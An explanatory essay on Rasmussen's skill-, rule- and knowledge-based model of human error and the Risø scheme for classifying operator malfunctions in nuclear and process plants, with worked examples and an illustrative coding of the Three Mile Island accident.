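Rasmussen expected riskier tasks to be less frequent in a well-designed plant. Operators do the frequent tasks by habit, and designers have usually foreseen the simple mistakes and made many of them reversible. The most dangerous situations tend to be combinations of faults that nobody planned for, where operators have to improvise from a basic understanding of the plant. Short cuts therefore work best where errors do the least harm, but operators who learn them during routine work also use them in emergencies.

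Rasmussen traced the danger to the cues that people learn to rely on. A cue may *characterise* a state of the plant, meaning that it usually accompanies that state, without *defining* it. A low level during pumping characterises ordinary use, but a leak can produce the same reading. Experience gives operators little reason to learn the difference, because the convenient cue is nearly always right. Rasmussen proposed displays whose overall pattern includes the readings that define the state, so that operators could tell the two states apart at a glance. He also wanted displays to create some doubt in unusual situations, since people start to reason only when they notice they are uncertain.

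### What Rasmussen based the model on

Much of the evidence came from verbal protocols, which are records of people talking aloud as they work. Rasmussen collected some from operators starting up power stations. He and his colleague A. Jensen also analysed 40 protocols from technicians looking for faults in electronic equipment.

The power station operators said little about how they reached their conclusions. They mostly stated the plant's condition and what they would do next, and they seldom read out a number or mentioned a plan. They described their thinking in more detail only when something unfamiliar came up. The technicians said much more. In ordinary workshop conditions they moved rapidly from one measurement to the next and judged each one separately. They kept to their familiar search routines even when they could have found the fault sooner by thinking carefully about the information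 they already had. When measurements were unpleasant or risky to take, they reasoned more carefully from the ones they had.

Rasmussen interpreted the operators' silence as a sign of automatic processing. He thought it less likely that they had simply found it difficult to keep talking for long periods. The protocols alone cannot show which explanation is right. When a member of the audience asked him which parts of mental processing a protocol can reveal, he answered, "So far I don't know." Another asked whether talking aloud disturbs the work. Rasmussen replied that he and Jensen had discussed possible improvements with the technicians after some 30 protocols, and that the later protocols showed no significant change in method. This suggests that practised routines are hard to change, but it involved no comparison between technicians who talked and technicians who worked in silence.

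The protocols have a further weakness as support for the model. Rasmussen found those from trained operators so hard to analyse that he needed a model to organise them, but he was using the same protocols to develop that model. He therefore planned to go back and forth between the protocols and the model, and to check the results with other methods, such as simulator experiments.

Event reports provided a different kind of evidence because they record performance that broke down. Rasmussen drew on an argument by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of research on human problem solving, that a well-adapted person's behaviour mostly reflects the surroundings and reveals only a few limits of the mind. On this view, we learn more about how operators think when one opens the wrong valve than when one handles the tank correctly, which mainly shows how the tank works. According to Hollnagel and colleagues,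 the error categories drawn from the 200 American reports covered most of those cases. That is a fair test of whether the categories are useful, but a weak test of the theory, because Rasmussen consulted the same reports when he drew up the categories.

The Risø group later studied a wider range of work. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) draws on studies in libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies as well as process plants and repair workshops.

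### Later tests and objections

Brain measurements can test the three levels without relying on what people say about their thinking. In *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment*, researchers recorded the brain activity of 37 professional air traffic controllers in realistic conditions and found features that distinguished the levels. This is good evidence that the levels correspond to some real difference in how people work, but it does not show that there are exactly three. Problem-solving is usually harder than following a procedure, which is usually harder than a routine, so a gradual increase in mental effort could also produce measurable differences between the tasks.

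Hobbs and Williamson's *A Circadian Rhythm in Skill-Based Errors in Aviation Maintenance* compared maintenance technicians' errors with the estimated share of staff at work at each hour. Skill-based errors were most common in the early hours of the morning, while rule-based and knowledge-based errors showed no statistically significant daily pattern. This difference is hard to explain by the demands of the work alone, since one might then expect tired people to have most trouble with the hardest tasks. The evidence is only suggestive, because a real pattern can fail to reach significance when there are few errors of a given type.

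The levels overlap, which is one objection to the model. An operator reasoning about a leak also recognises alarms by rule and turns knobs by skill within the same minute. Rasmussen himself described the levels as interacting rather than as alternatives, and said that the boundary between skill and rule depends on training and on how much attention the person is paying. The three terms therefore apply to parts of an activity, and an analyst has to say which part each term describes.

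That reply leaves analysts with a choice that can change the result, and so do the steps of the decision ladder. Hollnagel and colleagues considered a repair that goes wrong. If the technician misdiagnosed the fault, the analyst records a failure of identification. But the technician may have found the fault and correctly decided to replace the part, then planned the replacement badly after misjudging the internal state of the equipment. This can also be seen as a failure of identification, within the smaller task of replacing the part. The group classified such cases by the larger task, which makes this one a failure of procedure. They also normally classified only the first error in a chain, because routine reports contain too little information about the confused situation that follows. These conventions make records more consistent, but another group could reasonably choose different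 ones.

The model is also least detailed for knowledge-based behaviour, where the stakes are highest. Hollnagel and colleagues listed several typical kinds of error for skill-based and rule-based behaviour, but only one broad class for faulty reasoning, which covered people who had not adequately considered conditions or side effects. They hoped to divide this class further through studies in training simulators.

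Even when the levels are well defined, a report may not show which one applies. Leplat and Rasmussen accepted that nobody can observe mental functions directly, and that analysts must infer them from the task, the work situation and the outward form of the error. For example, a report might record only that the operator opened the extra valve and did not close off the leaking tank. The behaviour could have been skill-based, if the operator reached for the valve out of habit, or rule-based, if the operator followed the usual rule for a low fluid level. It could also have been knowledge-based, if the operator worked out that there was a leak and judged it too small to matter.

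Haar (2013), in *Developing of a qualitative classification method for usability errors after Rasmussen*, encountered this problem in a small study of people using a computer interface. Three raters used Haar's decision scheme to sort the users' difficulties by level, but they did not agree well enough to show that the scheme was reliable. Haar found no systematic flaw in the scheme and concluded that the raters had too little information, especially about what the users had intended. Routine event reports are likely to lack the same information. An interview soon after the event can supply some of it, because people can often describe the rule they followed or the reasoning behind a decision. Interviews help least with skill-based acts, which people perform without noticing how.

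## The outward error, the failed mental step and the mechanism behind them

The scheme that Rasmussen and colleagues proposed in March 1981 has no heading for skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based behaviour. An analyst records which of these levels of control was involved only indirectly, by identifying the psychological process through which a mental step failed. The analyst finds that process by following question charts by Hollnagel and colleagues.

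### Seven descriptions of one event

The human part of the scheme has seven main facets. Taylor and Rasmussen's operator, who while on the telephone switched off the primary cooling pumps instead of the secondary ones, can illustrate all seven. If the suspicion about the telephone routine was right, an analyst might complete the record as follows.

| Facet | What the analyst records | Possible entry for the pump error |
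|---|---|---|
| Task | The work the person was doing | Operation: manual control |
| External mode | The visible form of the malfunction | Act on the wrong component |
| Internal malfunction | The mental step that went wrong | Execution |
| Mechanism | The psychological process behind it | A habit from another task took over |
| Cause | The event or change that led to it | Distraction by another person |
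| Shaping factors | General conditions that a specialist has to judge | Overlapping tasks |
| Situation factors | General conditions that staff can tick on a form | Familiar task, day shift |

Situation factors and shaping factors are the same kind of thing. Rasmussen and colleagues separated them only because plant staff can note the shift or the noise level on a checklist, while identifying boredom or conflicting goals takes some analysis.

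The list of tasks runs from designing equipment and writing procedures to administration and management. It divides testing and repair more finely than most other work, into getting access, preparing the tools, doing the job and restoring the equipment. This lets an analyst distinguish a test done incorrectly from one done correctly after which somebody left a valve closed.

Most classifications are hierarchies, in which each event goes into one category within a larger one. An analyst might first divide errors into omission and commission and then divide each of those by mechanism. The pump error would go under commission. If the same telephone habit made another operator skip a step, that error would go under omission, and an analyst looking at either category alone would not see that the two errors shared a mechanism. Facets record outward form and mechanism separately, so the analyst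 can retrieve every case in which a habit took over, or every act on a wrong component.

There is also a problem of numbers. The scheme has 10 external modes, 8 internal malfunctions and 13 mechanisms, leaving aside the entries for "other" and "not stated". A hierarchy with a box for every combination would need

10 × 8 × 13 = 1,040 boxes,

though some combinations could never occur. Spread over that many boxes, 200 event reports would average about one report for every five boxes. The same 200 reports would supply an average of 15 cases for each mechanism, which is enough to start looking for patterns.

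Rasmussen and colleagues mainly wanted to keep the circumstances of each event in the data, so that researchers could later relate errors to working conditions. Hollnagel and colleagues expected that, once analysts had coded many events, statistical correlations would suggest which mechanisms go with which features of a job. A designer could then look for those features in a new control room and predict the likely errors there.

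This plan depends on keeping the mechanism separate from the other facets. External modes and internal malfunctions describe what went wrong with a particular task, so they change when the task changes. The group intended the mechanisms to apply to any task. An analyst also can't deduce the mechanism or the level of behaviour from the task.

### What an observer could see

Before filling in the human facets, the analyst traces the event backwards in search of a technical fault. If there is one, the analyst describes it in the terms of the European component database. If there is none, the event counts as a human malfunction, and the analyst records the last piece of equipment reached as the point where the person and the plant interacted. This rule is practical, but it makes human malfunction the default. An intermittent electrical fault that left no evidence would probably be recorded as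 a human malfunction.

The external mode is the observable effect of the malfunction on the task, and it describes how the malfunction started the chain of events that followed. The ten modes fall into four groups:

- *The person does not carry out the specified task properly.* The person may leave out the whole task, such as the weekly test of a standby pump, or a single act, such as reopening a valve after the test. The person may also do it inaccurately, at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
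- *An erroneous act affects the system under treatment.* Here the person does the wrong thing to the right component, acts on the wrong component, or acts at the wrong time.
- *An extraneous act affects some other system.* A technician repairing a pump steps back and knocks a switch on the next cabinet.
- *The act does harm only in coincidence* with another human activity, normal or erroneous, or with a technical condition.

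Timing appears in two groups because a badly timed act can do harm in two ways. If an operator starts the standby pump too late, the damage comes from the lack of water, and the specified task has in effect not been done. If an operator opens a drain valve while a tank is still full, the damage comes from the act itself. Swain and Guttmann had counted both of these, as well as steps done in the wrong order, as errors of commission. Rasmussen and colleagues instead grouped wrong order with the unperformed tasks.

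Extraneous acts are hard to predict, because an analyst who works through the steps of a pump repair will not come across the switch on the next cabinet. Rasmussen and Pedersen therefore told analysts to also list, for each task, the systems nearest to the equipment and those structurally or functionally connected to it.

Rasmussen and colleagues used the term "sneak path" for harmful coincidences. Suppose a repair crew has opened a pipe, relying on a closed valve upstream to keep it dry. Elsewhere, an operator opens that valve during an ordinary transfer, and hot water pours out over the crew. Opening the pipe and opening the valve are both acceptable on most days. Rasmussen and Pedersen wrote that such paths arise from minor mishaps in simultaneous activities and become dangerous only with a very specific combination and timing. The two diesel generators that were out of service together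 are a similar case.

Searching one task at a time will miss sneak paths, so Rasmussen and Pedersen proposed looking for them by deliberately designing accidents. The analyst first lists what could do harm, such as a store of hot water or a toxic chemical, and whom or what it could reach. Next, the analyst works out which malfunctions and human acts would open a route from one to the other. Finally, the analyst asks how small changes in the plant, together with ordinary work going on at the same time, could produce that route. Rasmussen and Pedersen presented the method as still under development and hoped it would help with major overhauls and refuelling, when many crews work at once and it is hard to tell from the written procedures who will be doing what.

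### Which mental step failed

The internal malfunction is the step in the person's decision-making that went wrong or that the person skipped out of habit. The steps come from the decision ladder. Hollnagel and colleagues turned them into a chart headed "What failed?". The analyst answers its seven questions in a fixed order and stops at the first "no".

Suppose that a cooling pump stops, a reactor vessel begins to heat up, and plant policy is to shut the process down.

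| Question for the analyst | Step that failed if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator realise that something had to be done? | Detection | The operator does not respond to the temperature alarm |
| Did the response fit the actual state of the plant? | Identification | The operator takes the high reading for a faulty thermometer |
| Did the operator's overall goal agree with plant policy? | Choice of goal | The operator knows that the pump has stopped but tries to keep production going |
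| Did the intended state of the plant suit the goal and the situation? | Choice of target state | The operator puts safety first but only cuts power to 80 per cent |
| Would the chosen task produce that state? | Choice of task | The operator wants a shutdown but only stops the feed, and the reaction continues without it |
| Was the sequence of acts right for the task? | Procedure | The operator starts a proper shutdown but closes the outlet before stopping the feed |
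| Did the operator perform each act correctly? | Execution | The operator follows the right sequence but presses the wrong button |

The proposal also has an entry for written or spoken messages that a person gives incorrectly. It would cover an operator who correctly decides to close valve 12 but tells a colleague on the telephone to close valve 21. The June chart has no question for this entry.

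The order of the questions matters because someone who misidentifies the state of a plant will usually choose an unsuitable task as well, and an analyst who began with the task might never find the earlier failure. The question about identification also covers people who skip that step. An operator who answers every temperature alarm with the same reflex never examines the situation, so strictly speaking he or she has not misread it. The analyst still records a failure of identification, because the response does not fit the state of the plant.

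The question about goals compares the operator's goal with plant policy, so an operator who follows the policy passes even if it puts production ahead of safety. To record the bad policy, the analyst would have to open a separate entry under management, which would require evidence about decisions that is seldom included in control room reports.

Hollnagel and colleagues left the decision ladder's observation step out of the chart because faulty observation can spoil any of the later steps. An operator may misread one gauge while working out what is wrong and another while planning the shutdown. The analyst records the first as a failure of identification and the second as a failure of procedure, and puts the misreading itself under the mechanism.

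### How the step failed

For the mechanism, Rasmussen and colleagues wanted the analyst to identify how the mental resources a person applied failed to match what the task required, whatever the cause. In the names of the mechanisms, "stereotype" means a fixed habit.

| Group | Mechanism | Level of behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Stereotype fixation | Skill-based, where the situation needs attention |
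| | Familiar association short cut | Rule-based, where it needs reasoning |
| | Stereotype take-over | Skill-based |
| | Familiar pattern not recognised | Knowledge-based, where a rule would do |
| Input of information | Information not received or sought | Mainly knowledge-based |
| | Misinterpretation | Mainly knowledge-based |
| | Assumption in place of observation | Mainly knowledge-based |
| Recall | Forgetting an isolated act | Rule-based |
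| | Mistake among alternatives | Rule-based |
| | Other slip of memory | Rule-based |
| Inference | Side effects or conditions not considered | Knowledge-based |
| Physical coordination | Motor variability | Skill-based |
| | Topographic misorientation | Skill-based |

"Discrimination" here means choosing the right level at which to control one's own behaviour, and three mechanisms describe failures to do so. In a fixation or a short cut, the person relies on habits or rules when the situation calls for more thought. Someone who fails to recognise a familiar pattern instead reasons at length about a problem that has a standard answer.

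The second chart, headed "How it failed", takes the levels in turn, beginning with skill. The analyst asks whether the situation was routine and the operator had a highly practised way of handling it. If so, the fault must lie in how the operator carried out the routine, and there are three possibilities.

*Motor variability* is a lack of manual precision, such as using too much or too little force or timing a movement badly. For example, a mechanic might overtighten a bolt and strip the thread. The class also includes other departures from good craftsmanship.

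In *topographic misorientation*, the person means to work on the right object and remembers its label correctly, but goes to the wrong place by following an immediate sense of location. For example, in a plant with identical pump rooms on two floors, a technician sent to pump 2B might leave the lift one floor too early, walk to the usual corner and start work on pump 1B.

In a *stereotype take-over*, the person also starts with the right intention, but a strong habit from another activity takes over while they are thinking about something else. For example, a driver who sets out for the dentist may end up at work.

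If the situation was not routine, the analyst asks whether the operator responded to the change. An operator who carried on as usual has shown *stereotype fixation*. For example, an operator on the daily round opens a drain valve even though a repair tag is hanging from the handle. The operator opens the intended valve and follows the normal habit for it, but the habit fails because conditions are no longer normal.

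Fixation can occur even when the operator is attentive. Rasmussen and colleagues noted that the cues for caution may be missing altogether, and that the analyst should deal with this under the cause or the internal malfunction rather than the mechanism. If the repair crew had forgotten to hang the tag, the mechanism would still be fixation, but the investigator would look for a remedy in the crew's work.

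If the operator did notice the change, the analyst asks whether normal know-how or a written procedure covered the situation, and if so, whether the operator realised it. When the situation was covered but the operator did not realise it, the mechanism is *familiar pattern not recognised*. For example, an operator might see an ordinary pump failure that happens to set off two unusual alarms, mistake it for a new problem and spend ten minutes working out a response that was already in the procedures.

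An operator may know which procedure to use and still fail to recall it properly. The scheme has three mechanisms for this:

- *Forgetting an isolated act.* The act is isolated because nothing in the surrounding work prompts it and leaving it out has no immediate effect on the steps that follow. The technician who tests a safety system has the result before the time comes to reopen the test valves, and could go home without noticing that they are shut.
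- *Mistake among alternatives.* The person remembers the right kind of act but picks the wrong member of a pair, such as up for down, left for right or A for B.
- *Other slip of memory.* This covers names, figures and the like. A technician might set an alarm to the pressure limit of the pump that the plant replaced last year.

Andersson and Liwång (1985) listed failure to reset systems after repair among the important reasons why standby safety systems are unavailable. Their *Human Errors in Test and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plants* was the final report of a Nordic project in which Rasmussen and Pedersen took part.

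If the operator recalled the procedure correctly but made an error in carrying it out, the analyst goes back to the questions about skilled acts. A person who follows a rule still has to turn a handle or press a button, so errors of movement occur in rule-based work too.

In the remaining situations, which no rule covers, the analyst first asks whether the operator realised that reasoning was needed. An operator who did not, and who reacted to one familiar cue among the available information, has taken a *familiar association short cut*. Unlike an operator with a fixation, this operator has seen that something needed to be identified. The 1965 power station operator who recalibrated the frequency meter when he should have disconnected load seems to fit this definition, since Taylor and Rasmussen supposed that such readings had always come from bad meters in the past.

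If the operator did set out to reason, the error may come from the information he or she collected. With *information not received or sought*, the person is not attentive enough to notice the available cues, as when an operator never looks at a flow meter on a back panel. *Misinterpretation* covers misread instruments and texts and misunderstood messages. In *assumption in place of observation*, the person fills a gap from memory or by guessing, for instance by assuming that a valve is still open because it was open at the start of the shift. The definitions are broad enough to apply to routine work, where people also mishear instructions.

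An operator with the right information can still draw the wrong conclusion. The classification lists one mechanism for this, *side effects or conditions not considered*. For example, an operator who has correctly traced a leak to a pipe might close off the pipe, forgetting that it also supplies cooling water to a pump.

Fixed questions make it easier to see how many mechanisms can cause the same outward error. A technician who closes valve B instead of valve A may have mixed up the two letters, misheard an order, walked into the wrong room, followed a daily routine out of habit or reached clumsily and caught the wrong handle. The external mode in each case is an act on the wrong component, but the remedy depends on the mechanism. The plant might relabel the valves after a mix-up of letters, have staff repeat orders aloud after a misheard one, and move the handles further apart after a clumsy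 reach.

The analyst cannot always tell from the evidence which mechanism was at work. In the pump case, the telephone makes a take-over the most interesting explanation, but the operator might also have made a mistake among alternatives, since "primary" and "secondary" are the kind of pair that people confuse. The scheme includes an entry for unidentified mechanisms, and an honest analyst would often have to use it.

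### One class for all faulty reasoning

The class for side effects or conditions not considered has to cover all errors in reasoning itself. These include misidentifying the situation, failing to foresee the consequences of a chain of events, forming an improper intention, and overlooking a hidden condition, such as a valve that somebody left closed earlier.

Hollnagel and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for grouping these together. In practised work, each kind of mental step tends to go with a particular kind of process, so the step that failed is a good clue to the mechanism. In reasoning, a person uses the same sort of causal thinking to find out what is wrong, choose a goal and plan a response, so it is hard to tell from the failed step how the thinking failed.

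They also had little evidence for subdividing the class, since event reports do not describe trains of thought. Until simulator studies could provide more, they asked reporters for good free-text descriptions of these cases. They warned readers not to treat the categories as final.

This limits what an analyst can do with the class. If a plant assigns 15 reports to it, the coding does not show whether staff lacked knowledge of the process, could not see how two systems depend on each other, or understood both but ran out of time. A designer would want to respond differently to each. Some of the missing detail may appear under causes, which have an entry for inadequate knowledge or instructions, but only if the investigator found out what the operator knew.

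### Conventions and what they cost

Two analysts can accept all these definitions and still code an event differently, because a single job contains many smaller decisions. The Risø convention describes the failed step at the level of the overall job, so a misjudgment in the middle of a correctly chosen repair counts as a failure of procedure. The reasons for this were practical. Hollnagel and colleagues argued that skilled people consciously decide only on the broad plan and leave the details to routine, and that event reports rarely give enough information to find a wrong decision further down. Rasmussen and colleagues also thought that the broader coding was more useful to people designing better aids for the work. However, because the convention codes failures of identification inside a job as "procedure", a plant that counts only the entries under identification will underestimate how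 often its technicians misjudge the state of the equipment.

Coding only the first malfunction in a chain of decisions loses more information. Suppose an operator blames the gauge for a low reading when the tank is leaking, and spends several minutes recalibrating the gauge while the boiler runs low. The operator then realizes what has happened, hurriedly lets in cold water, and cracks the hot metal. Under the convention, the internal malfunction is identification and the mechanism is a familiar association short cut. But the external mode has to describe the act that led to the stated consequences, which was letting in the water. Someone searching the database would find a misjudged gauge and a cracked boiler in one record, with no account of how one led to the other.

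Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledged that in complex situations the recorded data would not preserve the causal relation between the internal malfunction and its external effect. They accepted this loss because people can do so many different things after a wrong decision that only a detailed study can make sense of them. Taylor and Rasmussen had made a similar point in 1976, when they called the human element "the imp of the system" and held that nobody can predict what an inventive person will do after making an error. Another reason for accepting the loss was that report writers usually trace an event back to a plausible explanation and stop, so the malfunction they are most likely to record is the one that first caused the operator to go wrong.

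These are good reasons not to guess at the later steps, but they may contain the most useful lesson. In the boiler example, the first error itself did no damage, and a clear warning against adding cold water might have saved the boiler. A database that records only the error involving the gauge will direct attention to gauges rather than to warnings like this one.

R. W. Pew and colleagues in the United States used an alternative method for serious events. They interviewed the staff involved and reconstructed emergencies decision by decision along a time line, noting what the operators knew or believed, expected and intended at each critical point. This method keeps the whole chain of decisions, but Rasmussen and colleagues thought such interviews feasible only immediately after an event. Plants also could not do this for every minor fault, such as a blown fuse.

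The convention applies to one line of decisions, but an event can contain several. If a repair crew and a control room operator both make errors, or a component fails as well, the analyst may code each part as a separate event, with a shared plain-text description. This helps with sneak paths, where no single person's record would explain the outcome.

It remains unclear where a line of decisions begins. Andersson and Liwång described a study of diesel generator failures that covered three possible origins of human error: the organisation, the design of the task, and the performance of the work. Many errors that appeared during the work came from planning mistakes at the organisational level. If a mechanic follows a bad work plan, the first malfunction is the planner's. The 1981 scheme can record it, because its list of tasks includes administration and management, but only if the investigator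 continues past the mechanic. Which malfunction counts as the first therefore depends on the stop rule.

### What the 200 reports contributed

Many of these choices come from the 200 American event reports that Rasmussen analysed in 1980. Testing, calibration and repair were well represented in the sample, which Rasmussen and colleagues gave as one reason for dividing those tasks so finely. Because the typical mechanisms covered "the larger part of the cases", Hollnagel and colleagues concluded that plants could classify most events straight away and save detailed investigation for the rest.

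Rasmussen and colleagues gave no counts when they drew on this analysis in their proposal. "The larger part" could mean 60 per cent of the 200 events or 95 per cent. The difference matters because the scheme is supposed to make detailed study unnecessary, and at 60 per cent, 80 events would still have needed it.

Even exact counts of event reports would distort the relative frequency of the mechanisms, because corrected slips are not reported. Suppose a plant's staff press a wrong button 1,000 times a year and correct 99 per cent of these slips because a lamp lights up at once. They also forget 50 isolated acts and discover 20 per cent of them in time. The plant will file 10 reports of wrong buttons and 40 of forgotten acts. Forgetting will therefore appear in the reports four times as often as pressing the wrong button, although it happened only a twentieth as often. Omitting an isolated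 act has, by definition, no immediate effect on the work, so forgotten isolated acts will probably make up a large share of any collection of event reports.

This bias is partly welcome for safety work, since the errors that nobody notices are the ones that can disable a standby generator. It is more harmful to psychology, because a researcher who used the reports to find out how people generally go wrong would overestimate failures of memory and underestimate slips of the hand.

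### Predicting errors in a new task

A risk analyst can also use the facets in reverse, to work out what might go wrong in a task before anyone performs it. Rasmussen and Pedersen compared two ways of doing this for a planned and familiar job.

One approach starts from the external modes. For each step of the job, the analyst asks what would happen if the technician left it out, did it inaccurately or did it to the wrong component. This is the simpler approach, and it requires only knowledge of the task and the plant. But it treats each mistake as a separate event and leaves out errors of intention, in which people carry out the wrong plan correctly.

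The other way is to start from the mechanisms and ask how each could operate in the job. This can reveal mistakes with a common cause. Suppose a technician calibrates three pressure sensors, any one of which can trigger a safety shutdown, and has a one in 1,000 chance of setting each one wrongly. If the errors are independent, all three sensors will be wrong once in a billion calibrations. But if one error in ten comes from misremembering the correct pressure, and the technician uses the same wrong figure on every sensor, all three will be wrong about once in 10,000 calibrations, or 100,000 times as often. Without considering slips of memory, an analyst who examines wrong settings one sensor at a time would have no reason to look for this shared error.

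Rasmussen and Pedersen recommended starting from mechanisms to analyse risk, and from external modes when the only question is whether the task will succeed. Starting from mechanisms takes much more work. Researchers in the Nordic project developed the approach into a search method for test and maintenance tasks, drawing on reported errors from Nordic and American plants. They examined ten sample cases and ran one trial application. Andersson and Liwång found the method useful for checking existing test procedures and designing new ones, but so laborious that plants should reserve it for work vital to safety.

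## Causes and working conditions, with Three Mile Island as the example

Knowing which mental step failed, and by what mechanism, does not explain why it failed on a particular day, when the operator may have thrown the same switch correctly for years. Rasmussen and colleagues looked for the explanation in two categories. A *cause* is an event, or a change in the person's normal working conditions, that leads to the inappropriate act. A *shaping factor* or *situation factor* is a general condition that changes the probability of a malfunction without triggering one.

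A telephone call that interrupts an operator is a cause of error because it begins at a definite moment and the operator would probably have finished the task correctly without it.

Under this definition, fatigue on the night shift is a general condition rather than a cause. Rasmussen and colleagues gave it as an example, along with poor ergonomic design and noise that is loud but normal for the workplace. A tired operator is tired for hours and still performs most acts correctly. Fatigue therefore cannot explain why the operator turned the right handle at 3.05 and the wrong one at 3.10, although it may explain why such errors are more common at night.

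A badly designed panel is a working condition, like fatigue, rather than a cause, because it is present on every shift. Two identical handles, for example, sit side by side even on shifts when nobody confuses them.

Small changes to these examples reverse the coding. If an operator has to work a double shift because a colleague is ill, the extra shift is a cause because it is a change from normal. The same is true if engineers swapped the two handles over the weekend. A telephone that rings every few minutes, all day, every day, is closer to background noise, which is a working condition.

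### The statistical reason for the distinction

Rasmussen and colleagues drew the line there because they wanted to estimate error rates, and for that purpose it helps to tie causes to events that someone can count. In simplified form, the reasoning is:

expected malfunctions = (number of tasks × chance of a spontaneous error) + (number of disturbances × chance that a disturbance leads to an error).

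Suppose that the staff of a plant operate valves 10,000 times a year and spontaneously choose the wrong one once in 5,000 attempts, or twice a year. Telephone calls also interrupt the work 400 times a year, and one interruption in 100 leads to a wrong choice, which adds four errors. A second plant has the same valves and workload but only 50 interruptions a year, so its staff should make about 2.5 errors. An analyst who applied the first plant's overall rate of six errors per 10,000 operations to the second plant would predict six errors, more than twice as many.

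Fatigue and bad control panels affect this sum by raising or lowering the two probabilities. They have no separate term because they are not events that can be counted over a year.

### What counts as normal

The weak point in the definition is the word "normal", because a cause can become a shaping factor once a plant's staff get used to it. An operator might miss an alarm while 50 others are lit. If those 50 lights stay lit all year, they are only a shaping factor. If the panel is usually dark and they came on that morning, they are a cause, namely a distraction, even though the display is the same.

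This is defensible because the 50 alarms in the second room help to explain why the operator missed one that morning rather than the day before. The alarms in the first room were also lit the day before, so they cannot explain the timing, but they may explain why its operators miss more alarms than operators elsewhere. Both facts are useful, and an analyst using the scheme can record them.

Counting only the causes of errors can hide bad working conditions. Hollnagel and colleagues traced each malfunction either to a change in the external conditions of the task or to spontaneous variability within the person. If the conditions are permanently bad, nothing external has changed, so the analyst has to put the error down to spontaneous variability. In a plant with terrible panels, most errors could then appear in the table of causes to come from the staff. The panels would show up only in a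 separate table of shaping factors.

### Why did it fail?

Hollnagel and colleagues provided a third chart of questions, headed "Why did it fail?", for finding the cause. The analyst works down the main questions and, when the answer to one is yes, chooses between more specific causes.

| Question for the analyst | Possible causes if the answer is yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did a change, event or fault in the plant interfere with the task? | Interfering task, if the signal called for action; otherwise distraction by the system | An alarm calls a technician away from a half-finished test; a burst of steam startles an operator |
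| Did other people draw the operator's attention away? | Interfering task, if a supervisor or colleague requested new work; otherwise distraction by another person | A foreman asks for help with another pump; a visitor asks a question |
| Did a change in the plant or in the plan for the task demand too much? | Excessive physical demand, excessive demand on knowledge or training, or incorrect instructions | A valve needs closing within five seconds; nobody has told the operator about new pipework; the new drawing is wrong |
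| Did sudden illness or injury incapacitate the operator? | Operator incapacitated | The operator faints |
| Was there any other external cause? | Other, to be specified | |

If every answer is no, the analyst records spontaneous human variability. This order guards against the habit of ending an investigation as soon as it reaches a person, but only if the investigator has enough information to answer the questions. Suppose that external events led to 60 of 100 malfunctions and that report writers mentioned the event in half of those cases. An analyst who takes a missing mention as a no will count 30 external causes and 70 spontaneous errors, when the true number of spontaneous errors is 40. Rasmussen and colleagues included a "not stated" entry, which is the correct choice when a report lacks this information. They described their list of causes as illustrative.

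The March list of causes also has some entries with no clear place in the June chart. It separates wrong information about the present state of the plant, such as a false reading, from inadequate knowledge or instructions. The nearest place for a false reading on the chart is under incorrect instructions, where it fits awkwardly. The list also has entries for intentional acts and sabotage. If a technician deliberately skipped a check, an analyst using only the chart might record a spontaneous error.

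### The conditions of work

The shaping factors form three groups:

- *Goals and intentions.* The person may give too much weight to one aspect of the work, such as speed, accuracy or avoiding delay. Someone may also take on more than the task requires, regard the task as secondary, or have conflicting goals.
- *Mental load and resources.* These include a badly designed workplace, overlapping tasks, and inadequate general education or training.
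- *Affective factors.* These are social factors, boredom from having too little to do, time pressure and fear of failure.

The situation factors cover noise, light, radiation, physical discomfort, whether the shift was a day or night shift, and whether the event came at the beginning, middle or end of the shift. Rasmussen and colleagues advised against recording individuals' physiological or psychological characteristics in event reports. A plant therefore cannot use the scheme to determine whether a few people account for most of its errors, but staff may be more willing to report events if the form does not assess their personalities.

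Hollnagel and colleagues wrote a separate guide for mental load. The analyst first asks whether the work situation departed from normal practice or from conditions generally accepted for such tasks. If it did, the analyst considers every factor in the group instead of stopping at the first that applies. This makes the industry's own practice the standard. If every control room of a certain period has confusing panels, an analyst could answer no to the first question and never consider the panels. The guide partly makes up for this by having the analyst also ask whether the people analysing the event had considered modifying the design. This helps expose a poor industry standard, but it also means an investigator with more ideas for improvements will record more shaping factors.

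The situation factors also include how well prepared the person was for the task. Rasmussen and colleagues called a task familiar if the person does it often enough to rely on know-how. An unfamiliar task needs special planning, or comes up so rarely that the person needs written instructions. A task is "on schedule" if there is time to plan or rehearse it, and "on demand" if the plant or a special order requires it unexpectedly.

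| | On schedule | On demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The monthly test of a standby pump | Restarting a pump that trips every week |
| **Unfamiliar** | Replacing a large valve for the first time during an overhaul | Responding to a combination of faults that nobody foresaw |

An unfamiliar task on demand is the hardest of the four, because the person has to diagnose the situation, plan a response and carry it out at the same time. A crew replacing a valve for the first time can plan the job in advance and look for mistakes in the plan before starting work.

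### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant stopped. Without this water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water became hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

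The emergency feedwater pumps started as designed, but a closed valve in each of their two lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. An operator found and opened the valves about eight minutes into the accident. Meanwhile, the falling pressure had automatically started another set of pumps, which inject emergency cooling water into the reactor. The operators soon switched one of these off and cut back the flow from the other. The reactor core later became uncovered, and about half of it melted.

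The official inquiries finished before the Risø scheme existed, so the coding below is only an illustration. The closed valves and the decision about the injection pumps have separate records because they may have involved different people and neither led to the other.

### The closed feedwater valves

Staff had closed both valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps and may have forgotten to reopen them. But investigators could not rule out that the testers did reopen them and that someone closed them again by mistake, either elsewhere in the plant or in the control room during the first moments of the accident. The table compares two of these possibilities.

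| Facet | If the testers forgot to reopen the valves | If an operator closed them during the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Test: restoring the equipment | Operation: manual control |
| External mode | Omission of an act | Act on the wrong component |
| Internal malfunction | Procedure | Execution |
| Mechanism | Forgetting an isolated act | Mistake among alternatives, or a habit that took over |
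| Cause | Not known | Possibly an interfering task |
| Shaping factors | Not known | Overlapping tasks, poor panel design |
| Situation factors | Familiar task on schedule | Unfamiliar task on demand, night shift |

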